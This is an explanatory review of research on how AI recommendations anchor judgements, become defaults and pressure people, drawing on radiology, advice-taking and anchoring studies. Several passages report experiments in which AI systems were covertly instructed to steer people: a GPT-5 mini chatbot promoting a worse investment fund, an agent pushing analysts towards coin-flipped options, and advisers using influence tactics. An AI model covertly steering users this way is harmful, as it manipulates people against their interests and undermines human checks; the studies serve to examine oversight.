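# How AI recommendations anchor decisions, become defaults and create pressure to act

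## What can a recommendation do to the person who receives it?

An AI recommendation is an answer, an estimate or a course of action that an AI system gives a person who still has to decide. A radiologist may see a suggested rating beside a scan, and a loan officer may see a suggested verdict on an application. Both remain free to decide otherwise, and hospitals and banks rely on them to catch the software's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, lists mandatory human oversight as one of the two most often proposed safeguards. Such oversight depends on a person who can still reach a different answer after seeing the AI's and is willing to act on it. Psychologists, physicians and legal scholars have studied how much recommendations weaken that ability or willingness.

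### One radiologist, three effects

Radiologists classify mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS, where 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 suggest cancer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with a suggested category on the screen. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had written them. The experimenters made the first ten correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

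Every reading in that experiment came with a suggestion, so some of the gap between good and bad advice may come from correct suggestions helping readers rather than incorrect ones misleading them. Even so, readers who are right four times in five with good advice and one time in five with bad advice are basing much of their answer on the recommendation. This is probably due in part to anchoring, in which a value or option seen first pulls a later judgement towards it.

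A recommendation can also become the default, meaning the option that takes effect, or counts as normal, unless someone acts or argues against it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) covers 119 radiologists in the German screening programme. The software tagged more than half of all scans "normal" in the worklist before anyone opened them, and a separate tab let the radiologists read the tagged scans one after another. They spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged scan and 30 seconds on one the software had left unclassified. Part of that difference would exist without any tag, since the software picks out the easy scans. But a radiologist who agreed with the tag could move on, while one who found something suspicious triggered a consensus conference with colleagues.

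The German tag was a default only in the weaker sense of what counts as normal. Radiologists still decided every case; they sent 8,032 of the tagged scans to a consensus conference and found 20 cancers among them. Eisemann and colleagues also modelled a scheme in which nobody would read the tagged scans and the tag would be the result. Using the AI did not seem to harm detection. Radiologists found 17.6% more cancers per thousand women with it than without it, but they chose when to use it, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

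A recommendation can count against a radiologist who disagrees with it and turns out to be wrong. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a mock-jury experiment in which 282 people read about an invented lawsuit. An AI system had correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had also read it once before seeing the flag, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. The mistake and the injury were the same in both versions. In Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warned radiologists that if they disagree with the AI and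 are wrong, "this will be used against you".

So a recommendation can make it risky to object in front of others, even when it has changed nobody's mind about the scan. Sánchez points out that a doctor may also be liable for misdiagnosis after following an incorrect recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one. The doctor's behaviour depends on which liability they fear more. The mock jurors didn't judge any radiologist who had asked for more time, so their verdicts don't show how risky waiting would be.

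These effects can occur separately. The German software also had an alert for highly suspicious scans, which appeared only after the radiologist had read the scan and called it unsuspicious. The alert could not influence that first reading, but the radiologist then had to accept or reject it. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Showing the AI's rating late thus keeps it from influencing the first reading, but a radiologist who stands by that reading still has a disagreement with the AI to explain.

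### Following, overriding, holding off

Following a recommendation means deciding as the AI recommended, whether the radiologist checked the scan and agreed or barely looked at it. Overriding means deciding against the recommendation. The remaining option is holding off on a decision, for example by asking for an older scan to compare, calling a colleague, or saying "I don't know".

Holding off has its own risks. In the mock jurors' case, the patient received a drug against blood clots because the scan looked clear. A second scan might have revealed the bleeding, but for a patient with a clot it would have delayed a treatment that works best early. Holding off can also amount to following the recommendation, as when the AI's answer takes effect at five o'clock unless someone objects and the person is still thinking at five.

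"Defer" can mean yielding to someone's judgement or postponing a decision. "The doctor deferred when the AI disagreed" could therefore mean that the doctor accepted the AI's recommendation, or that the doctor put off the decision without accepting it. Using "follow" for the first meaning and "hold off" for the second avoids the ambiguity.

### Two measures of influence

When the answer is a number, researchers can ask for an estimate, show the advice, and ask again. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

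weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person guesses that a repair will cost 100 dollars, sees an AI estimate of 160, and settles on 124. The person has moved 24 of the 60 dollars toward the AI's estimate, which gives the advice a weight of 0.4. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, someone who adopts it scores 1, and someone who moves away from it scores below 0. The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate, because a change of a dollar or two then produces a huge weight. It also requires a first estimate, so it does not work for a radiologist who sees the AI's rating before forming a view.

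Whether a weight of 0.4 is too high or too low depends on how accurate the advice is compared with the person's own estimate. If neither the person nor the AI tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, the weight that gives the most accurate final estimate on average is *p*² / (*p*² + *a*²), where *p* is the person's typical (root-mean-square) error and *a* is the AI's. With typical errors of 20 dollars for the person and 10 for the AI, the best weight is 400/500, or 0.8, so the person who moved 0.4 of the way moved too little. If the two errors were swapped, the best weight would be 0.2, and the same move would be too large.

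For a choice between two options, the corresponding measure is the flip rate, which is how much more often people choose an option when the AI favours it than when the AI favours the alternative. If 70% choose option A when the AI favours A, and 40% still choose A when the AI favours B, the flip rate is 30 percentage points. If nobody reacts against the advice, 40% would choose A whatever the AI recommended, 30% would choose B whatever it recommended, and the other 30% would follow the recommendation. If some people do react against the advice, 30 points is the net effect, and the advice changes the choices of more than 30% of people.

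### Why agreement proves little

Counting how often people agree with an AI can overstate its influence. Members of the same made-up group agree with the AI 70% of the time when it favours A and 60% of the time when it favours B. If it favours each equally often, they agree with it in 65% of cases, although it determines the choice of only 30% of members. People who ignored it would still agree with it half the time.

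Agreement rates overstate an AI's influence even more when the person and the AI are both competent. If a doctor and an AI system each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, make unrelated errors, and never see each other's answers, both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%. A hospital would therefore log 82% agreement even though neither influenced the other.

Even when a recommendation is proven to influence people, that need not be a fault, because following good advice is sensible. Jason Collins, a writer on behavioural economics, argues this in Collins (2025), *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, using two experiments that Rastogi and colleagues published in 2022. Online workers predicted from a student's records whether the student would pass a class. The experimenters told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose training examples to match. They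 then reversed eight of the AI's predictions in the first experiment's 36 test trials, which reduced its accuracy to 58%. The workers had between 10 and 25 seconds for each answer, so they could hardly delay. Many followed the reversed predictions, and the researchers described this as anchoring bias. Collins replies that people who have good reason to think an adviser is 85% accurate should rely on it, and that the error lay in what the experimenters had told them.

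The second experiment supports his objection. Workers without the AI did better than workers with it when the AI was wrong, and worse when it was right. In Collins's reading, every condition that made workers less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones, and overall accuracy barely changed. Measuring only the cases where the AI was wrong would have made this trade-off look like an improvement.

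Researchers who want to isolate the influence of advice therefore have to break the link between the recommendation and the correct answer, and they do it in several ways:

- They give wrong advice. If people who would have answered correctly alone now give the AI's wrong answer, shared competence cannot explain the match.
- They choose at random which option the AI favours. The merits of the options are then the same for both groups, and any difference in choices comes from the recommendation. The flip rate needs this design.
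- They give a value that carries no information, such as a number from a wheel of fortune. No movement towards such a number is justified, so this is the one design in which influence by itself amounts to error.

Medical studies usually test the influence of AI recommendations by giving people wrong advice, which requires a comparison with decisions made without AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, counted an answer as biased if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. On its own, that count includes trainees who would have made the same mistake without help. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees sometimes revised a rating because the AI's output pointed them to a finding they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted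 the AI more than themselves. The revised rating alone doesn't show whether a trainee looked at the image again or deferred to the AI.

Tests with wrong advice are also weak evidence of how often harm occurs. Sánchez notes that the advice in the Dratsch experiment was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use. Such an experiment measures how susceptible readers are to wrong advice, but the harm in a real clinic also depends on how often the advice is wrong.

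### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, even when the output is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, and their paper *Automation Bias* defines the tendency through two kinds of error. Acting on a wrong recommendation is an error of commission, and missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm is an error of omission. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a related experiment in which 80 students flew a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The students who had only the flight instruments responded far more reliably.

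Both errors occur in radiology, though not always together. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers made errors of commission when the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist. They rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. The very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

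People can treat the absence of an AI warning as a recommendation to move on. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the British breast screening programme examine the same 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%. Readers did not raise more false alarms on healthy scans that the AI had wrongly marked. They correctly cleared 39% of these scans with the AI, compared with 21% without it. A low suspicion score may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy scan that six of the ten readers marked as suspicious when unaided but only two marked with the AI, whose marks carried scores of 35 and 10 out of 100. The sizes of these effects are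 uncertain because the group was small, the AI round always came second, and the researchers had over-represented the AI's errors in the test set.

It is doubtful that machines have special authority when they give medical advice, although the term "automation bias" suggests they do. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled for some as coming from an AI system and for others as from a human expert. The advice made their diagnoses worse to a similar extent under either label.

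## How does a recommendation anchor a judgement, and is that a mistake?

The best-known demonstration of anchoring is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), an article on the mental shortcuts people use when they estimate. They rigged a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100 so that it would stop at 10 or 65. After spinning it, they asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it stopped at. The participants then gave their own estimates. The median was 25% for people who saw 10 and 45% for people who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

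The two numbers on the wheel were 55 points apart and the median answers were 20 points apart, so about 36% of the gap between the anchors carried over into the answers. None of the gap should have carried over, because a number from a wheel gives no information about the United Nations.

People can also anchor on a number they have produced themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave other students the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, and the correct answer is 40,320. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and then extrapolated much too little.

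### Why a meaningless number might matter

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. A person starts from the anchor, moves towards more plausible values, and stops too soon. Some later researchers think stopping early is sensible because it gives up some accuracy to save time. In either version, people with more time should end up further from the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, did not find that pattern in four studies with 898 people. Anchoring disappeared in two of the studies, which used a visual scale or a choice between two alternatives so that people could answer faster. The researchers recommend discarding the current version of the theory, but they still think some other adjustment model has the best prospects.

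Another explanation is selective recall. The psychologists Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed that someone who considers whether the answer might be 65% thinks of facts that would fit 65%, and those facts are still in mind when the person makes an estimate. A radiologist who sees the word "suspicious" might likewise search a scan for suspicious features. The evidence for this theory is also shaky, since Harris and colleagues reported in 2019 failing to replicate one of its key results.

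Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon suggested that the anchor changes how people use the scale without changing their beliefs. After someone has thought about 15 pounds, 1,000 pounds seems like a lot, even for a giraffe. This shift could affect an estimate in dollars or percentages, but it can hardly explain why someone picks "pass" over "fail".

Finally, people may treat the anchor as information. Collins gives the example of a quiz question asking whether Elvis Presley was older or younger than 75 when he died. A listener may reasonably suspect that the questioner had a reason for choosing 75. The wheel of fortune was meant to rule this out, and it did so if participants believed the spin was random. With an AI recommendation, the suspicion is usually correct, because the developers built the system to be informative. People may therefore move towards a recommendation because it is evidence,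 because it is an anchor, or for both reasons, and only the movement due to anchoring is a mistake.

### Advice that people know to be useless

One way to separate the two is to give people advice and tell them that it is worthless. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017) did this in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, which reports four experiments on estimating quantities. Participants should have given the advice no weight, but they systematically moved their estimates towards it. This shift remained after the researchers controlled for how much participants used the advice on purpose, and it did not depend on the quality of the advice. Schultze had already found signs of the problem in a dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* (2010), in which people gave a lot of weight to advisers who seemed competent but could not fully discount useless advice.

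Studies in this field usually find that people give advice too little weight. Advice improves their estimates, but would improve them more if they relied on it more. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists possible reasons, including that people anchor on their own first estimate, and that they know the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind the adviser's.

Anchoring can thus explain both why people give advice too much weight and why they give it too little, so it is a weak explanation unless an experiment shows which value was the anchor. A person's own first estimate and the AI's recommendation may also both act as anchors at once. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts' final estimates reflected their own first assessment slightly more than the AI's, and the AI's influence grew under time pressure.

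### An AI described as 85% accurate

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022) applied the adjustment theory to AI advice in the two experiments with student records that Collins criticises. The AI was a simple statistical model. In the first experiment, 47 workers practised on 15 records. After each attempt they saw the correct answer and the AI's prediction, and these results seemed to confirm the promised 85% accuracy. In the test that followed, the AI was right only 58% of the time.

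On the eight questions with reversed predictions, a worker could be right only by disagreeing with the AI. Workers did so 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that workers start from the AI's answer and need time to move away from it. They estimated that each extra second raised the rate of disagreement by about 1 percentage point, but the estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8). Collins adds that workers may have followed the AI unless they saw a clear reason not to. More time would then help them spot such a reason, even if they were not adjusting from an anchor.

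Rastogi and colleagues also gave a formal definition of anchoring bias. They multiplied the odds from three sources, each raised to an exponent: the person's prior beliefs, the student's record, and the AI's prediction. Anchoring bias means that the exponent on the AI's odds is above 1. For an AI that is right 85% of the time, the odds are 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 to 1. An unbiased worker (with an exponent of 1) who believes the 85% figure should therefore follow the AI unless everything else they know favours the other answer by more than 5.7 to 1. Because an unbiased worker would also agree with the AI often, frequent agreement cannot establish that the exponent is above 1.

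This supports Collins's objection that following a source described as accurate is not a bias. Collins argues that a few odd-looking predictions should barely change a worker's belief in the 85% figure, just as two heads in a row should barely change the belief that a coin is fair. How much participants should trust what experimenters tell them is a separate question. Experimental economists forbid deception partly because it reduces that trust.

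### When the person and the AI disagree

An example shows how much depends on the stated accuracy. Suppose each question has two equally likely answers, a person is right 65% of the time, and the AI's errors are unrelated to the person's. The table shows what would happen over 10,000 questions.

| | AI right 85% of the time | AI right 58% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 5,525 | 3,770 |
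| Only the AI right | 2,975 | 2,030 |
| Only the person right | 975 | 2,730 |
| Both wrong | 525 | 1,470 |
| Share of disagreements in which the AI is right | 75% | 43% |

When the AI is 85% accurate, it and the person disagree on 3,950 questions, and the AI is right on 2,975 of them, or about 75%. Someone who knows only these averages should follow the AI every time. A 58% accurate AI is right in only about 43% of disagreements, and someone who always follows it drops from 65% accuracy to 58%. A person who has been told that this AI is 85% accurate will make that mistake even if they reason correctly from what they were told.

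Such a person would also struggle to learn the truth just by counting disagreements. Over the 36 questions in Rastogi's test, they should expect about 14 disagreements with the better AI and 17 with the worse one, but chance alone shifts each count by about three in either direction.

If the person and the AI tend to make the same errors, there is more reason to follow the more accurate of the two when they disagree. Suppose the person and the 85% accurate AI are both right on 6,000 questions instead of 5,525. They then disagree on only 3,000, and the AI is right on 2,500 of those, or 83%.

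But the 65% figure is an average, and people know more about some cases than others. If someone has good grounds to be 90% sure of an answer and an AI that is 85% accurate disagrees, the AI is right only about 39% of the time, so the person should override it. Collins's objection therefore justifies following the AI in most disagreements, but not all. To find a bias, researchers would need to know how sure each person was before seeing the recommendation, but Rastogi and colleagues asked workers how confident they were only after showing them the AI's answer.

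### How sure people were before the advice

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, measured beliefs before and after AI advice. Each of 377 participants in the United States saw 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person pictured was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's assessment, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. The slider had no preset position, so that it would not itself act as an anchor. Either answer could determine their bonus, which gave them a reason to report both honestly.

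Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, implies that people who are unsure should change their estimates most. If an 85% accurate AI recommends "over 21", someone who thought that 50% likely should move to 85%, a change of 35 points. Someone who thought it 5% likely should move to about 23%, a change of 18 points. Kovach and colleagues instead found that people moved furthest when they had been nearly certain and the AI contradicted them, less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when the AI confirmed a strong belief. This happened whether or not the researchers had told participants how accurate the AI was.

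People's answers seem to be pulled towards a fixed point, more strongly the further they are from it, as they would be if people anchored on the recommendation. Two updating rules of this kind predicted the average answers better than a flexible version of Bayes's rule. A more innocent possible explanation is that people who say 5% are overconfident and the AI's disagreement makes them realise it. Kovach and colleagues leave the psychological cause open.

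The movements were also small, averaging 7 percentage points towards the recommendation. This fits Collins's further claim that people more often give AI advice too little weight than too much. Collins reanalysed data from a 2018 forecasting experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people could alter a statistical model's forecasts. The alterations made no overall difference to accuracy in one group and reduced it in another. Collins also cites a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI usually do worse than the better of the two would alone, except in creative tasks.

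Vaccaro's result supports Collins only where the AI does better than the person. There, a team that does worse than the AI alone must have overridden it in the wrong cases. Where the person does better, a team that does worse than the person alone must have followed the AI too often. Collins argues that the AI is ahead in most statistical tasks, but it was not ahead in Rastogi's second experiment, where the researchers hid three useful facts about each student from it. The AI was right about 60% of the time, workers without it 61.9%, and the groups of workers with it between 61% and 61.9%. The trade-off that Collins noticed explains this near-tie. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, workers without it were right 61.8% of the time, and the groups with it between 36% and 44%.

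### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

The AI in these experiments gave only an answer, but a chatbot can also give reasons. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested a chatbot's influence on a choice with one clearly correct answer. Participants first decided how much to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value.

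For someone who invests 100 units at a time, the first fund leaves (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.2 units after fees, and the second leaves (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.2. Gains and losses in the index change both figures by the same proportion, so the second fund is better for this investor however the index performs. The first fund is better for anyone investing 66 units or less at a time.

The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and was instructed to promote a randomly chosen fund. Investors did not know about this instruction. Other investors talked to a human adviser, who earned £2.50 if they chose the promoted fund. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund.

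| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Flip rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 |
| Lay human adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 |

When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, it cut the share of correct choices by 29.3 percentage points, about twice as much as lay advisers did. The difference between the chatbot and professional advisers was too small to be reliable, partly because only 200 investors talked to a professional. Even among people investing more than 66 units at a time, the share choosing correctly fell from 87.7% without advice to 48.4% when the chatbot promoted the worse fund.

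These results can be explained without anchoring. The chatbot discussed the funds' fees in about nine out of ten conversations, so investors were responding to arguments as well as to a recommendation. The same model identified the better fund 99% of the time when the researchers simply asked it to, so investors were also right to think it competent, but they mistakenly assumed that its advice was meant to help them.

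That defence is weaker for investors whose chatbot was presented as the bank's. They knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice, but they didn't know which choice would trigger it. Greubel and colleagues expected this warning to make investors more sceptical, but it had no detectable effect.

To find out why the chatbot was more effective than the human advisers, the researchers had GPT-5 mini rate every conversation for persuasiveness from 1 to 9, without telling it which advisers were human. The chatbot's conversations averaged 6.2 and the human advisers' 4.7. Adjusting for these scores reduced the chatbot's advantage from 12.2 points to 2.2, or to 6.3 when the analysis also adjusted for writing style. A model may favour its own text, but Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from another company, gave similar results. Testing anchoring separately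 from persuasion would require a chatbot that names a fund without giving reasons.

### Whether the pull lasts

Greubel's investors chose only once, so they could not learn from a bad outcome. In *Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025) gave people advice repeatedly and showed them the results after every round. In their first experiment, 107 people played firms that set prices between 10 and 100. Three firms competed in each of ten rounds. The cheapest earned its own price and the others earned nothing, so each firm did best by undercutting the others. An algorithm recommended prices averaging about 55, far above what competition should produce.

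Players who received individual recommendations started with prices about 7 units higher than players without advice, a difference significant only on a one-sided test. They then cut their prices by more than 2 units a round on average, as they learned that high prices lost. Players without advice kept their prices roughly level.

The recommendations still mattered, however. Players with individual advice priced above it only 3.6% of the time. The figure would have been 10.8% if the same recommendations had arrived in random order, so players were responding to the particular number they saw. Rebholz and colleagues describe the advice as a soft upper bound, but even without anchoring, players who expect rivals to follow their recommendations have a good reason not to price above their own. The 3.6% figure also combines all ten rounds, so it is weak evidence that the effect lasted to the end.

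The second experiment had 129 people in fixed groups of three, who chose how much to produce in each of 25 rounds. The more they produced in total, the lower the market price. If all three produced 24.75 units, each earned about 613 a round, and none could earn more by changing only their own production. If all three cut production to 16.5, each earned about 817. For some groups, the algorithm worked out each player's most profitable response to the rivals' last moves and then recommended producing 8.25 units less than that. Players in these groups ended the game producing less and earning more than players in any other condition.

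Cutting production is profitable only if the other players cut too. A player who went down to 16.5 alone, while the rivals stayed at 24.75, would earn about 545. The biased advice kept its influence because all three players received it and profited together. In the pricing game, where following the advice lost money, most of its influence faded. That looks more like players learning from results than like a fixed anchoring effect. Such learning depends on quick feedback, which a radiologist who has misread a scan may not get for months.

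### Which results need anchoring

When people have a reason to trust a number, that trust can explain why they move towards it, without any anchoring. People had no such reason with the wheel of fortune or Schultze's useless advice but moved anyway, so anchoring is needed to explain those results. Rastogi's workers had been given a reason to trust the AI. So had the radiologists in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. Greubel's investors heard arguments and Rebholz's players had rivals to consider, so they too had other reasons to move. Anchoring may have contributed in all four cases, but none of these experiments can show that it did. Kovach's results come closer to showing it, because people who were nearly certain moved more than Bayes's rule would predict, though overconfident first answers could produce the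 same pattern.

An AI recommendation therefore probably has some anchoring effect beyond its value as evidence. If Schultze and colleagues are right that this effect does not depend on the quality of the advice, it may improve decisions when the AI is accurate, by pushing people towards advice they would otherwise underuse. But if the AI is no better than chance, any shift the effect causes in their judgement is a mistake.

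## How strongly are experts pulled, and do they notice?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing the code for a statistical analysis, running it and discussing the results. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) begins with the usual assumption that experts who use agents still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption on 50 professional analysts in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. The agent was Claude Code, an Anthropic product, and all three researchers have ties to the company.

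### Fifty analysts and a coin

The analysts worked in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect. Each spent about an hour on data from an invented farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend either extending it to all farms or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of roughly 3% to 4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the experiment.

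The analysts faced four technical decisions before making a recommendation. Each of these decisions, like the recommendation itself, had two defensible options. Turner (2026) reproduces the full set in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust productivity levels for other differences between farms | Compare how much each group changed over time |
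| Which farms the estimate covers | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| How to weight the farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it |

In KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a coin flip that the analysts did not know about determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, leave the data alone, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

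Across the four technical decisions, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. The flip rate was lower, at 72 percentage points, because analysts who ignored the agent would still have matched it half the time.

Many analysts probably had no opinion for the agent to change. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated a preference before they had taken a side, and in 39% they neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. But the agent also swayed analysts who had taken a side. They switched 60% of the time when it contradicted them, compared with about 7% when it agreed.

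The experiment used one task with synthetic data, and nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. They also instructed the agent to take a side, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. An ordinary agent might argue less one-sidedly, but it would still favor some options. When the researchers ran the agent without these instructions, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

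That consistency could make separate analyses look more independent than they are. Suppose two analysts never speak to each other, but their agents favour the same options and each analyst follows the agent 86% of the time. The analysts would make the same choice in about 76% of decisions (0.86² + 0.14²). If the decisions were independent of one another, the analysts would match on all four about a third of the time, compared with one time in 16 if they tossed coins. A reader of both reports could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. According to IT之家, the researchers warned of such a false consensus, including in reviews of AI safety.

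### A weaker effect on the conclusion

The agent's preference had less direct effect on the final recommendation. The flip rate was 17 points (*p* = 0.069). If the preference made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, which is above the conventional 5% threshold. Each analyst made only one recommendation, so the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. The agent may also have made analysts more willing to recommend a policy that their own estimate contradicted, but the evidence for that is weaker (23 points, *p* = 0.110).

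A smaller effect makes sense at this stage, because the analyst already had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with, which left less room for argument. But the estimate depended on the four earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues predicted each recommendation using only the coin flips for those four decisions, and were right 82% of the time. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The 82% is a rough figure, because four coin flips have 16 possible outcomes and there were only about three analysts for each. Still, it suggests that an agent can largely determine a conclusion by influencing the choices that lead to it, even if the analyst then reads the estimate correctly.

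The analysts had good reasons to work with the agent. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with the agent. Analysts who coded less well than the agent were right to trust its code, but they may have also trusted it on questions that coding skill doesn't help answer, such as whether small farms should count as much as large ones.

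### Persuaded, or going along?

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Nobody suspected that someone had set the agent's preferences in advance, and analysts who had followed it every time were as confident in their recommendation as the other analysts.

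Some of the analysts probably found the agent's arguments convincing, but others may have gone along with it without changing their minds. An analyst who is convinced that yield per hectare is the better measure will choose it, give the agent's reason, and regard the choice as their own. An analyst who doesn't care which measure to use and wants to get on with the job will choose it too, and if asked for a justification later, will probably give the only argument they have heard. Because the choices and written answers look the same in both cases, they don't establish that the agent changed the analysts' minds without their noticing, and Herdagdelen and colleagues leave the question open.

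The 15% figure also doesn't show how many people were aware of the agent's influence. Someone who has to justify a statistical method will naturally talk about the data and the method, and may think "the agent suggested it" is a poor answer. The 60% who switched sides don't show this either, since people can abandon a position because they hear a better argument or because they can't be bothered to defend the old one. Giving the analysts a second dataset without an agent might have helped, because those who had been persuaded should make the same choices again, while those who had gone along would have no particular reason to.

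The difference matters to anyone relying on the analyst as a check, because an analyst who just went along has approved the recommendation without considering a reason for it. A persuaded analyst has at least considered a reason, though perhaps only one side of it.

Experts could misreport what influenced their judgement long before AI agents existed. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed price influenced their valuations as strongly as it did the students'. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the estate agents mostly denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement. The listings contained no arguments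 for their prices, so persuasive arguments cannot explain the effect. A price does carry some information about what a house is worth, so the estate agents who denied using it could have defended doing so.

People can also be satisfied with an adviser that is working against them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues with 233 participants, who were not experts. They rated options for a financial or emotional decision before and after talking to an AI adviser. Two of the three advisers were secretly meant to promote a worse option, and one of those also used established influence tactics. In the financial scenarios, these two advisers shifted preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points. Yet 86.8% and 78.9% of participants called them helpful, compared with 97.5% for the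 neutral adviser. Satisfaction did fall, but a company that surveyed its users would probably not see ratings this high as a warning.

### When there is a right answer

Radiologists can make a mistake by following a suggestion, unlike the analysts, whose two options were both defensible in any single decision. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the least experienced radiologists were right 59.9 percentage points less often when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right. For the most experienced, the drop was 36.8 points. These drops are roughly comparable to flip rates, and both are smaller than the analysts' 72 points.

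The two groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, one group answered correctly 19.8% of the time and the other 45.5%, so even the better group missed more than half of the answers. A hospital whose AI is usually right could therefore work for months without discovering which of its radiologists would catch a mistake.

*Stuck on Suggestions*, the experiment with 28 pathology experts, separates automation bias and anchoring, two biases that the mammography results combine. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. They had limited time for half of the patches in each round.

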